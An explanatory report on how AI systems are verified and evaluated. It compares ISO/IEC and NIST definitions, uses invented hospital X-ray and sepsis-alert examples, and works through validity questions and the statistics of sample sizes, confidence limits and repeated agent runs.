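# Evaluation as a way of verifying AI systems: the specialised analyses and when each is used

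## Verification, validation, testing and evaluation: what the words mean

Engineers verify and validate a system before anyone relies on it. Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Engineers can check an AI system in broadly three ways. They can prove mathematically that a model of the system has some property, run the system in an artificial environment that imitates the real one, or evaluate it, which means measuring and observing what it does and judging the result against stated criteria. Standards bodies use these words in conflicting ways, so a supplier who reports that a system "passed evaluation" may mean any of several things.

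### What there is to check

An AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output and often contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the function's outputs fit a large collection of examples. Ordinary software around the model fetches inputs, puts them into the right form and acts on the output.

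An imaginary hospital program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its training data are old X-rays that radiologists have labelled. The model takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code pulls each new image from the hospital's records, shrinks it to the size the model accepts, and displays an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. A fault in the labels, the model or the resizing code can spoil the result, so engineers have to check the whole system.

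With conventional software, they would compare the program with a written description of what it should do. The X-ray program has no such description at its core, since no radiologist can write down, pixel by pixel, what a collapsed lung looks like. According to the online entry *Testing*, AI developers often specify a system by example, by a quantity to optimise, or by feedback from users and surroundings, without a written specification that anyone could apply. They can still write requirements for the system's results, such as a minimum share of collapsed lungs it must find, but no single run can confirm a requirement on a rate.

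Outputs also vary. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Other models always give the same answer to the same input, but a quite different one when the input changes slightly. The draft technical specification *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists both among the difficulties. (The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission write AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42.) It also lists changing surroundings. For example, engineers tested self-driving cars on roads full of human drivers. As more cars drive themselves, the traffic changes, and it becomes hard to know in advance what a test's right result would be. The system itself may also change, through software updates or new data.

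Engineers usually deal with complexity by taking a system apart and checking the pieces. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a future standard, gives several reasons why this works poorly for AI. Large models do not divide into units that an engineer can analyse separately, and training examples interact in ways that are hard to reason about. Knowledge is also scattered, because developers understand the model but seldom see how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know the purpose but have little insight into the model. NIST concludes that formal proof is not generally achievable for large models and that evaluators will often have to settle for probabilistic findings, which may stop being true as conditions change.

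### One system that passes and fails

NIST takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, a general standard on quality management. Verification ensures that a product meets the requirements its designers and developers started from. Validation ensures that it meets the requirements of a specified application or intended use. Someone verifying a product may need only its specification, but someone validating it also needs to know its users, setting and purpose, which a developer working at a distance may not know.

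Suppose a hospital's specification requires the X-ray program to find at least 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs in a set of archive images kept out of training, and to return each result within thirty seconds. The program finds 97 in 100 and takes twelve seconds, so on these figures it passes verification. When the emergency department starts using it, however, it misses many newly arrived patients with collapsed lungs. Most of the archive images of collapsed lungs showed patients who already had a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray, and the program's score depends mostly on whether the tube is present. The department bought the program for new arrivals, who have no tube. The program fails validation because the written requirement, though measured correctly, was a poor statement of what the department needed.

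The opposite can happen too. A program that takes thirty-five seconds breaks the specification, and the department might never notice.

ISO/IEC claim only that "some AI systems" can be verified, and they put the same limit on validation. This caution seems right. A hospital may want its software to be considerate towards frightened patients, but an evaluator can't verify this until someone turns it into criteria the evaluator can apply. NIST also expects that some requirements will be hard to make precise enough to verify.

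Machine-learning developers add to the confusion by calling the cases on which they tune a model "validation data", though tuning has little to do with validation in the engineering sense. They also call the cases they save for a final measurement "test data". NIST considers the double use of "test" harmless as long as readers can tell the two meanings apart.

### Two schemes for the same words

ISO/IEC treats verification and validation as a broad field that includes testing. Another part of the field is verification and validation analysis, which has three branches: formal methods (mathematical proof and related techniques), simulation, and evaluation. The draft takes this layout from an older software testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1. According to Clause 5.1, the analysis "complements but does not involve testing". Evaluation here has a fairly narrow meaning, as one of three alternatives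 to running tests.

NIST's outline, released for comment in July 2025, reverses the order and makes evaluation the general concept. Evaluation covers any determination, quantitative or qualitative, of how far something meets documented criteria, provided that the method is also clear and documented. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one of many methods of evaluation. It must follow a specified procedure that others can repeat, and it must determine measurable characteristics. A company that compares software vendors is evaluating them in NIST's sense, even if it runs no tests.

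The words are also used more loosely. The entry *Testing* lists assessment, evaluation and measurement as synonyms of testing, and much everyday writing about AI treats them as synonyms too.

The two official schemes conflict. One of NIST's examples of testing is scoring an AI system on how many inputs from a specified dataset it answers correctly. This is a simple benchmark, and ISO/IEC list performance benchmarking under evaluation, the part of their scheme that is supposed to involve no testing. Taken literally, the ISO/IEC sentence would rule out even a confusion matrix (a table of a classifier's right and wrong answers), because someone has to run the classifier to fill it in. The sentence may mean only that testing produces results and analysis is what people then do with them. The draft offers some support for this reading, since it describes how analysing a set of test results can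 lead to further test cases, but the sentence's wording is blunter than that.

SC 42, the subcommittee responsible for the ISO/IEC draft, may have to settle the disagreement, because NIST intends to submit its text to the committee that represents the United States there. NIST's comment period and the first ISO/IEC ballot both closed on 12 September 2025.

From here on, *evaluation* means judging a system's measured or observed behaviour against stated criteria. This definition keeps the ISO/IEC division between evaluation, proof and simulation because the three produce different kinds of evidence. *Testing* means running the system under a specified, repeatable procedure and recording the result. As in NIST's scheme, testing is a means to an evaluation because it produces the record to be judged. An evaluation serves verification when its criteria are the stated requirements, and validation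 when they are the needs of the intended use.

### Where the schemes strain

A *user acceptance test* is the hardest case for the ISO/IEC draft. Suppose the emergency staff work with the X-ray program for two weeks and then decide whether the hospital should keep it. Clause 6.3 lists user acceptance testing as a form of evaluation, but clause 5.1 excludes testing from the whole analysis, which includes evaluation. On a plain reading, the clauses contradict each other. In NIST's scheme, the trial is an evaluation whose goal is validation. It is also testing if the staff work through fifty prepared cases with a fixed script and a pass mark, but not if they use the program during two weeks of ordinary shifts, since nobody could repeat those. Under the definitions adopted above, the trial is an evaluation either way, as long as the staff have said beforehand what would count as acceptable.

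Suppose the program also drafts written reports, and three radiologists read two hundred of them. Clause 6.3 does not name expert panels, but they fit nowhere else in the ISO/IEC scheme because they are neither proof nor simulation. NIST's definition covers them because it allows qualitative judgement. NIST warns that qualitative methods such as interviews can introduce subjectivity if evaluators use them carelessly, and the same applies to a panel. The reading comes close to a test if the radiologists use a written grading scheme that a second panel could apply to the same reports. Its purpose depends on what the radiologists are asked. Asking whether any report leaves out a finding on a given list checks a requirement, while asking whether they would be content to sign the report is nearer to validation.

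The schemes split differently over *code review*, in which an engineer looks for mistakes in the code that shrinks the X-ray images by reading it, without running it. ISO/IEC groups this with testing. *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), the companion part on testing, includes guidance on reviewing AI systems and their documents through inspections, walkthroughs and technical reviews, which software testers call static testing. NIST would probably call the review an evaluation for the purpose of verification, and would hesitate to call it testing unless the engineer followed a strict procedure. In this report's vocabulary it is neither testing nor evaluation, because nobody observes any behaviour, but it still contributes to verification. A reviewer may spot that the code cuts off the edge of each image, a fault that an average score could hide for months. The reviewer would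 learn almost nothing from reading the model's millions of numbers in the same way.

### What the draft lists as evaluation

None of the five terms that the ISO/IEC draft itself defines is "evaluation". Clause 6.3 refers to a companion document on quality evaluation, ISO/IEC TS 25058, and then gives examples of analyses in five groups:

- cross-validation (training repeatedly on part of the data and measuring on the rest), checks on the tuning of hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training), performance benchmarking, and confusion matrices;
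- ROC curves with the area beneath them, and precision-recall curves, which show how a classifier's errors change as its threshold moves;
- SHAP and LIME, two techniques for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output, together with saliency maps, which mark the influential regions of an image, and partial dependence plots, which trace how the average output varies with one input;
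- counterfactual analysis, which looks for changes to an input that would change the output, along with user acceptance testing and trials of explanations with users;
- detection of model drift, tracking of computing resources, feedback loops, and continued monitoring with periodic re-validation.

This list is mixed, and an analysis on it becomes an evaluation only when it comes with a criterion. A confusion matrix gives figures that an evaluator can compare directly with a requirement. A saliency map gives a picture, and an evaluator can use it to judge a model only after someone states what a good picture would be. Tuning hyperparameters is part of building a model, and a feedback loop is a way of organising the work.

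The list also reflects a change in how ISO/IEC describes evaluation. In the original proposal for the project, ISO/IEC described it as a study of how people perceive an AI system and how the system influences its surroundings, and named evaluations of user objectives, interpretability and transparency. That description did not include error counts and curves, which headed the list by 2025.

Three annexes cover particular analyses in more detail, as guidance rather than requirements. Annex A covers measures of calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Annex B covers the qualitative evaluation of explainability, meaning how well people can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, and Annex C covers benchmarking. The free sample of the draft ends partway through the clause on simulation, so the public cannot read the next clause, 7.4, on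 how to carry out an evaluation. The table of contents shows that clause 7.4 cannot be long, because it starts on page 18 and Annex A starts on page 19, whereas formal methods take up about seven pages. Its two headings, "General" and "Specialized evaluation analyses", can contain little more than pointers to TS 25058 and the annexes.

All of this comes from a first draft that was not approved. ISO/IEC (2022) registered the project as TS 17847 on 10 November 2022 and later made it the third part of a series called *Testing of AI*, even though it covers methods that do not involve testing. The first ballot ran from 18 July to 12 September 2025, after which the draft went back to the committee. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second draft, numbered 42119-3.2, for formal approval on 6 February 2026. The specification still appears to be unpublished. The web store of the American National Standards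 Institute lists ISO/IEC's second draft (2026) as the most recent version, and ISO (2026), in the August issue of its bulletin *ISO Update*, does not list the specification among the documents published in July. The catalogue entries describe the scope of both drafts in the same words, but the list in clause 6.3 may have changed between them.

### Evaluation in the life of a system

The draft ties its analyses to the life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, the basic vocabulary standard for AI. The life cycle's stages include inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, and re-evaluation. ISO/IEC hold that formal methods can start early and that simulation has to wait for a prototype. The public text gives no starting point for evaluation, but under the definition adopted above, evaluation requires some behaviour to observe,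 so it can begin with the first trained model.

Stating the criteria comes earlier. At inception, the hospital could have required the X-ray program to find collapsed lungs *in patients without a chest drain*, and the failure would have shown up before anyone installed the program. During design and development, cross-validation and confusion matrices help the developers choose between candidate models. At the verification and validation stage, they run the chosen model on images they did not use to choose it. The staff trial should happen around deployment.

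Once the program is in operation, the hospital has to watch for changes that would make the earlier figures unreliable, such as a new X-ray machine or a different mix of patients sent for imaging. Re-evaluation then shows whether the program can stay in use or should go back to design and development. Retraining the model, even on mostly the same images, changes the adjustable numbers inside it, so the 97 in 100 measured on the old version is not evidence about the new one, which has to be measured separately.

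## From a requirement to a verdict: the steps of an evaluation and the argument behind it

A figure such as 97 in 100 becomes a verdict only after people have decided what to measure, which cases to test, and what score is good enough. They should make nearly all of these decisions before they see any results, because even an honest person who knows the figures can find respectable reasons for whichever choice makes the results look best.

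The example from here on is a hospital's sepsis alert; the hospital, the alert and all the figures are invented. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. The alert computes a score from each inpatient's temperature, pulse and blood results, and warns the ward staff when the score passes a threshold. The hospital requires it to detect at least 80% of sepsis cases. Evaluators run it on 10,000 held-out admissions, meaning past hospital stays that the developers did not use to train or tune the model. The patient had sepsis in 700 of these. The alert detects 560 of those cases and misses 140, and it raises 930 false alarms among the other 9,300 admissions.

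The alert found exactly 80% of the cases, but we can conclude very little from that without also knowing who chose the 10,000 admissions, what counted as detection, and when the developers set the threshold.

### Published processes

ISO/IEC 25040 (ISO/IEC, 2024) describes a general process for evaluating software, data and IT services in five steps: define, design, plan, execute and conclude. The edition it replaces (ISO/IEC, 2011) divided the work differently, so older guidance may use other names. ISO/IEC TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) is a technical specification for evaluating AI systems. Its clause on methodology is only a few lines long and refers the reader to 25040 for the process. The rest gives advice on particular qualities of an AI system, such as correctness, robustness and transparency. ISO has marked TS 25058 for revision.

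A newer process comes from NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation following the draft builds its own assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", from Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, which correspond to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages and stresses that the draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

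The nine steps discussed below line up with both processes, though the match with the TEVV-Athlon is approximate.

| Step | ISO/IEC 25040 | NIST TEVV-Athlon draft |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Define | Articulate and organize |
| Requirement, measure, acceptance criterion | Define, then design | Define and construct |
| Data, protocol | Design and plan | Define and construct |
| Run | Execute | Apply and measure |
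| Judgement | Execute | Synthesize and interrogate |
| Report | Conclude | Synthesize and interrogate |

NIST also has a narrower draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft divides the process into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmark evaluations cannot meet every objective, which is another reason to settle the objective before choosing a method.

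### Objective and requirement

The objective is the decision that the evaluation should inform, in this case whether to switch the alert on in the general wards. *JIS X 25040*, the Japanese Standards Association's draft translation of the ISO/IEC standard, distinguishes four purposes: choosing a product for a particular use, checking it against a government or industry standard, confirming that it meets agreed requirements, and judging how well it suits a market. Only the third is verification in the strict sense. An evaluator who combines several purposes must define the requirements for each separately.

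This rule matters most when results are disappointing. Suppose the alert had found only 70% of cases but had still done better than the paper chart that nurses use now. A supplier who had not fixed the objective in advance could present the evaluation as a comparison with the chart and report a favourable result, even though the hospital had not asked for that comparison.

The requirement comes next, and "detect at least 80% of sepsis cases" is too loose. In JSA's translation, a quality requirement must name the system, the characteristic, the conditions, the measure, the target value and its tolerance. Evaluators have to fill any gaps in the specification. A fuller version for the hospital might be "among adults on the general wards, the alert fires before doctors begin treatment for sepsis in at least 80% of the admissions in which sepsis develops." Without the words about treatment, an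 alert that fires an hour after the first dose of antibiotics would count as a success. If the evaluators first notice such late alerts during the count, they will have to argue about whether to include each one, already knowing how their decision will affect the result.

### Measure and acceptance criterion

The measure that fits this requirement is sensitivity, the share of real positive cases that the system detects. ISO/IEC TS 25058 calls for measures that suit the type of problem and the stakeholders' objectives. It also lists ways to gather the evidence, including expert panels, field trials, scenarios written by stakeholders, and metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output changes as it should when the tester changes the input in a known way.

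Even a simple share leaves the evaluator some choice in how to count. Some patients are admitted to hospital three times in a year. An evaluator can count each admission separately, or count each patient once and call the patient detected if the alert fired correctly during any stay. The second method tends to give a higher figure, and an evaluator who chooses the method after the run will know how much higher.

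The acceptance criterion is the value that the measure must reach and the confidence required. ISO/IEC TS 25058 gives no numbers because exact measurements and thresholds vary with each system, so the hospital has to justify its 80% itself, perhaps from the share of cases that staff already catch without help. According to JSA's translation, evaluators should also explain where their criteria came from and why they matter. That seems sensible, since round numbers like 80% are often just agreed on in a meeting.

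The required confidence is just as important. "At least 80%" may refer to the 700 cases in the sample or to all the cases the alert would meet in the long run. The alert passes on the first reading but fails on the second if the hospital demands the customary 95% confidence, because a sample of 700 leaves a margin of about three percentage points on either side. Once the cases have been counted, the supplier will prefer the first reading and the hospital the second.

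### Data and the threshold

ISO/IEC TS 25058 advises developers to build the training, validation and test sets from different data. It suggests using cross-validation to choose between candidate models, then running the chosen model on the test set, a step it calls back-testing, before deployment. The validation and test sets should represent actual operating conditions. Developers should also run the model on known cohorts, such as patients over 75, to check whether it has become biased for or against any of them.

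Testing on "different data" still allows a patient who was admitted twice to have one stay in the training set and the other in the test set. The two records differ, but the model may do well on the test record partly because it has already learned from the other. The hospital should therefore divide its archive by patient, so that all of a patient's records are in the same set.

It should also set its rules for excluding cases before anyone knows which cases the alert missed. Dropping fifty of the missed cases because of incomplete records would raise the result from 80% to 86%, and each exclusion might look reasonable on its own.

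Evaluators can protect test data by keeping it away from developers altogether. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports on a NIST programme that grades models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme prevents models from being exposed to the test data in advance and starts with models that handle both images and text. A hospital can get some of the same protection if its own staff hold the 10,000 admissions and run the supplier's software on them.

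ISO/IEC set no acceptance values, but they ask developers to agree on the model's own threshold with the business users, who for the sepsis alert are the doctors and nurses. A lower threshold finds more cases, but it also sends staff to more patients who are not septic. The clause does not specify when the threshold must be set. If it is still open when the developers see the test results, they can lower it until the alert catches its 560th case. This would produce a result of exactly 80% against a target of 80%. The hospital should ask when the developers fixed the threshold.

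### Protocol and run

The protocol records everything else needed to repeat the evaluation: the version of the model, the software around it, the treatment of missing values, the number of runs, and the person who decides doubtful cases. The plan in JSA's translation also covers schedule, tools, roles and budget, and all stakeholders must approve it. Planning is nominally the third of the five steps, but it should run alongside the first two, which need skilled staff of their own.

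In automated evaluations of AI models, another model often grades the answers. For these evaluations, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) treats four tasks separately: designing the protocol (with experiments to draw out what the model can do), writing the code, running the evaluation while tracking results, and debugging. When debugging, people look hard for faults in the code after a bad score but seldom after a good one, so the remaining faults tend to inflate the score. Evaluators can find many of the faults before the real run by running a trial on a few hundred admissions that will not count towards the result.

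During the run, evaluators follow the plan and write down what happens. JSA's translation calls for a record of the measurements and a log that can help show that the evaluation was sound. If the server fails after 6,000 admissions and the evaluators start again, they should log the failure and the restart. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether they restarted because of a fault or because the results from the first half were disappointing.

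### Judgement and report

ISO/IEC divide quality evaluation into three tasks. Evaluators measure a property, rate the measurement against levels set beforehand, and analyse the ratings together. The output may be a pass or fail, or it may be a score. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, considers a pass or fail sufficient for compliance with technical requirements, and gives a formula for an overall score:

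Q = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ)

Here each M is a measured value, B is the best known value of the same measure, and W is the weight of the measure's characteristic. Such a score can mislead badly when used for verification. Suppose an alert finds 60% of sepsis cases where the best comparable product finds 80%, but is available for as much of the time as the best product. With weights of one half each, Q is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.875, which looks respectable even though the alert falls far short of its requirement. Someone who sets the weights after seeing the measurements can also influence which product scores highest.

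ISO/IEC distinguish evaluation from assessment, which is the decision whether to accept, release or buy the system. The hospital might reject an alert that met the 80% requirement because the wards could not cope with 930 false alarms. The decision also determines how rigorous the evaluation must be. ISO/IEC expect high rigour for safety decisions in healthcare and aviation, and accept much less for a rough estimate early in a project.

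Evaluators should agree that there will be a report, and what it will contain, before they know the outcome, because a buyer who sees one favourable report cannot tell whether unfavourable ones were withheld. The list of report contents in JSA's translation includes the requirements, the plan, the results, the evaluators' qualifications, any limitations or exceptions, and whatever others need to repeat the work. The evaluators and the client review the results together before the report is final.

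Analysts can still look for surprises. They might notice afterwards that the alert misses most patients who take steroids, which can suppress fever. That would be valuable to know and might justify delaying the launch. But the admissions that suggested the pattern cannot also confirm it, so the hospital would need new ones to measure the size of the problem.

### The verification argument

When evaluators conclude from a result that a system meets its requirement, they rely on five premises:

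1. The requirement names a measurable property and a population.
2. The measure captures that property.
3. The cases represent the operating population, meaning the cases that the system will meet in use.
4. The result meets the acceptance criterion with the stated confidence.
5. The system behaves in use as it did under evaluation.

Therefore the system meets the requirement.

The count of 560 in 700 is direct evidence only for premise 4. The other premises rest on choices and background knowledge, and any of them can be false even if the count is correct. Premise 4 is also uncertain, so even a sound argument of this kind cannot make the conclusion as certain as a proof would.

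Premise 1 fails if the hospital asks for an alert that "supports timely sepsis care". The phrase specifies no countable property and no group of patients, so a result of 560 in 700 neither meets nor breaks the requirement. An evaluation may still be worthwhile, but it would not verify the requirement. NIST suggests in its 2025 outline that evaluators can often usefully assess an abstract quality, such as user satisfaction, without first breaking it into detailed metrics.

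### Premise 2 and validity

Suppose the evaluators identified the 700 sepsis cases from billing codes, which clerks assign after the patient goes home. These codes mostly record sepsis that a doctor noticed, so the alert's 80% detection rate is calculated correctly but mostly measures how well it finds recognised sepsis. The alert may find far fewer of the cases that nobody noticed, which are the ones the hospital most wanted it to find.

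This is a failure of validity, the degree to which a measurement supports the claim drawn from it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this concept from psychological and educational testing to AI. They hold that the same score can support one claim well and another hardly at all, so a test is not valid or invalid in itself. They describe this view as widely held but not universal.

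The main example from Salaudeen and colleagues is a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone might infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They call textbook accuracy a criterion, which is something evaluators can observe directly. (The word has a different meaning in "acceptance criterion".) They call mathematical reasoning a construct, which is an abstract quality that evaluators can only measure indirectly. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

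They consider the inference to textbook algebra reasonable because olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques. This reason is doubtful, since the contest sets problems that pupils can solve without university mathematics. Because textbook accuracy is a criterion, an evaluator who doubts the inference can check it by giving the system a hundred textbook questions, but an inference about reasoning can't be checked this directly.

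Sepsis falls somewhere between the two. Whether an admission carries a sepsis code is directly observable. Whether the patient had sepsis is less so, because no single test settles it and doctors have to infer it from signs of infection and failing organs. The framework has five forms of validity, and each raises a question about the alert:

- Content validity concerns coverage of the relevant cases. Do the 700 include patients whose sepsis began without a fever?
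- Criterion validity concerns agreement with an accepted standard, measured at the same time or later. Do the codes match the verdict of specialists who reread the notes?
- Construct validity concerns whether the measure captures the concept and not something else. Does the alert respond to sepsis, or to signs that a doctor already suspects it, such as an order for a blood culture?
- External validity concerns other settings. Would the figure hold in a smaller hospital?
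- Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. If managers rank wards by detection rate, will staff start to code sepsis differently?

Content validity and external validity overlap with premises 3 and 5. The worry about consequences resembles Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. Marks reports finding this law in the TEVV-Athlon draft.

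Mismatches between claims and measurements are common enough that NIST lists them among the open questions of AI measurement. But an imperfect measurement may still support a narrower claim, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out. The hospital could report that the alert detected 80% of the admissions *that later received a sepsis code*. This claim is true and somewhat useful, and readers can see from it what remains to be checked. To verify the original requirement, the hospital would have to pay specialists to review a sample of notes, including notes without a sepsis code.

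### Cases, chance and use

Premise 3 can fail even with perfect labels. Suppose the 10,000 admissions include only patients who had a blood test on their first day, because complete records are easier to work with. On the wards, a fifth of sepsis patients have no first-day test, and the alert detects only half of them. If it detects 80% of the rest, its sensitivity in use is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%, or 74%. Adding more admissions selected the same way would not reveal the problem, because they would also exclude patients without a first-day test.

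For premise 4, suppose the alert would detect only 78% of cases in the long run, which is below the requirement. In a random sample of 700 cases, it would still detect 560 or more about one time in nine, by luck. An evaluator who compares only the sample percentage with the target would pass the alert each time this happened.

Premise 5 concerns the system itself. Some systems keep learning after their evaluation, and Trenta notes that their measured qualities can then improve or worsen. For example, the sepsis alert might adjust itself whenever a nurse dismisses a warning. Nurses on a busy ward dismiss many warnings, including some correct ones, so over several months the alert would give fewer warnings and miss more cases. The old figure would then no longer apply, as with a retrained model. According to Trenta, this is why some manufacturers sell AI devices "frozen", with the learning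 switched off, so that buyers get the behaviour that the evaluators measured. The hospital around a frozen model can still change.

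## How many cases are enough: sampling error, repeated runs and cross-validation

The sepsis alert detected 560 of 700 cases, or 80%, but a different 700 patients from the same wards would have given a somewhat different count. The hospital cares about the share the alert would detect over years of use, and the 80% is an estimate of that share. The estimate will usually be slightly off because of which patients happened to be in the sample. This chance difference is called sampling error. Statisticians can calculate its likely size if the cases are independent of one another and are a random sample of the operating population.

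### What 560 out of 700 supports

Suppose the alert detects a share p of all cases in the long run, and the evaluators draw n cases. The share they measure varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. With p = 0.8 and n = 700, it is about 1.5 percentage points. In samples this large, the measured share roughly follows a bell curve (the normal distribution), so it is more than 1.645 standard errors above the true rate only about one time in twenty. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from 80% gives 77.5%, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit. The three-point margin mentioned earlier was wider because it covered errors in both directions, whereas here the hospital is only concerned that the alert detects a smaller share of cases than measured.

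Since 77.5% is below the required 80%, the evaluators have not shown that the alert meets the requirement. They have not shown that it fails either, because a true sensitivity of 82% is also consistent with the count. The alert would have had to detect about 577 cases, or 82.4%, to pass.

An alert that only just meets the requirement will therefore nearly always fail the evaluation. An alert with a true sensitivity of 83% has about two chances in three of reaching 577 detections, and one with 85% will almost always reach that number. If the hospital wants an alert with 83% sensitivity to pass four times out of five, it needs about 1,050 sepsis cases, which at the rate in its archive means about 15,000 admissions instead of 10,000. The hospital can calculate this before collecting any data.

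AI developers were slow to adopt this kind of arithmetic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that developers usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance, and urged them to print a standard error beside every score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agreed about error bars but objected to using the normal formula on small test sets. They simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake.

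Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which can handle rates near 0 or 1, or a Bayesian interval. The older "exact" method of Clopper and Pearson is safe but often wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for the sepsis alert, because the Wilson and exact methods both raise the pass mark by one case, to 578.

### When nothing goes wrong

Some requirements allow almost no failures. Suppose the hospital also requires that the alert's software freeze on no more than 1 admission in 10,000, and that it never froze during the evaluation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

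(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. With 10,000 admissions and no freezes, the rate is put below 3 in 10,000, which is three times what the hospital allows. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 admissions without a freeze. If one freeze occurs, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

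Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and medical writers have discussed it since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. It also explains why showing that a self-driving car is safe takes so many road miles. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to sets of prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts may still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If its true rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Kaur concludes that current test suites are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

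### Cases that come in groups

All these figures assume independent cases. Suppose instead that the 700 sepsis cases fall into 140 groups of five, each from one ward in one week. The same staff decided which blood tests to order, so if the alert misses one patient for lack of a test, it is more likely to miss the others. The standard correction divides the number of cases by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

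Here m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 5 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so the 700 cases are equivalent to about 389 independent ones. The lower limit drops from 77.5% to 76.7%, and the alert would need about 582 detections to pass. If r were 1, all the cases in a group would have the same result, and the hospital would have the equivalent of only 140 independent cases.

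Tests of language models often contain groups of questions about the same passage. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Allowing for these groups made the standard error of one model's score about three times as large.

Evaluators can also create groups by collecting several answers to each prompt. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response from its model Claude 2. The testers had collected five responses to each prompt, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would receive one. Kaur also warns that the design effect is an approximation, and that evaluators should not put a reduced count such as 389 into an exact formula meant for whole, independent cases. When grouping is strong, they need a statistical model that accounts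 for it.

### Running the system again

The sepsis alert always gives the same score for the same record, so running it twice on the same admissions gives no new information. Agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps using tools, can give different results each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Results still varied when the model was set to always choose the most likely next word, because rounding and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences.

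Those small differences can grow. In one case, two runs of an agent were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then the agent planned to search for a piece of code in one run, which ended in a broken program, and to check the source files in the other, which ended in a correct repair.

Many developers report improvements of two or three points from a single run of each system. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about 9 runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement reliably, and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found even more noise when they gave coding agents a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than average results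 did between combinations. Comparing two combinations on three runs each put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

Other systems are steadier. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents' scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three runs, but the agents' ranking barely changed. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% over five runs on 50 computer tasks, and 48 of the tasks got the same score every time. An evaluator can't tell from one run how steady a system is.

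An average can also hide unreliability. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated runs in which a model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. One success in five tries may be enough if the requirement is that the agent *can* do a task, but if a user will rely on it each time, the evaluator should count only the tasks it passes on every try.

Repeated runs do nothing about the choice of tasks. If an evaluator runs each of n questions K times, Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts:

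variance = (variation between questions + variation within a question / K) / n

Asking each question more times reduces the variance from randomness in the model's answers, but not the variance from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. GPT-6 Astra's five runs agree closely, but a different set of 50 tasks of the same kind could easily move its score by four points.

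### One set of questions, or all questions like them

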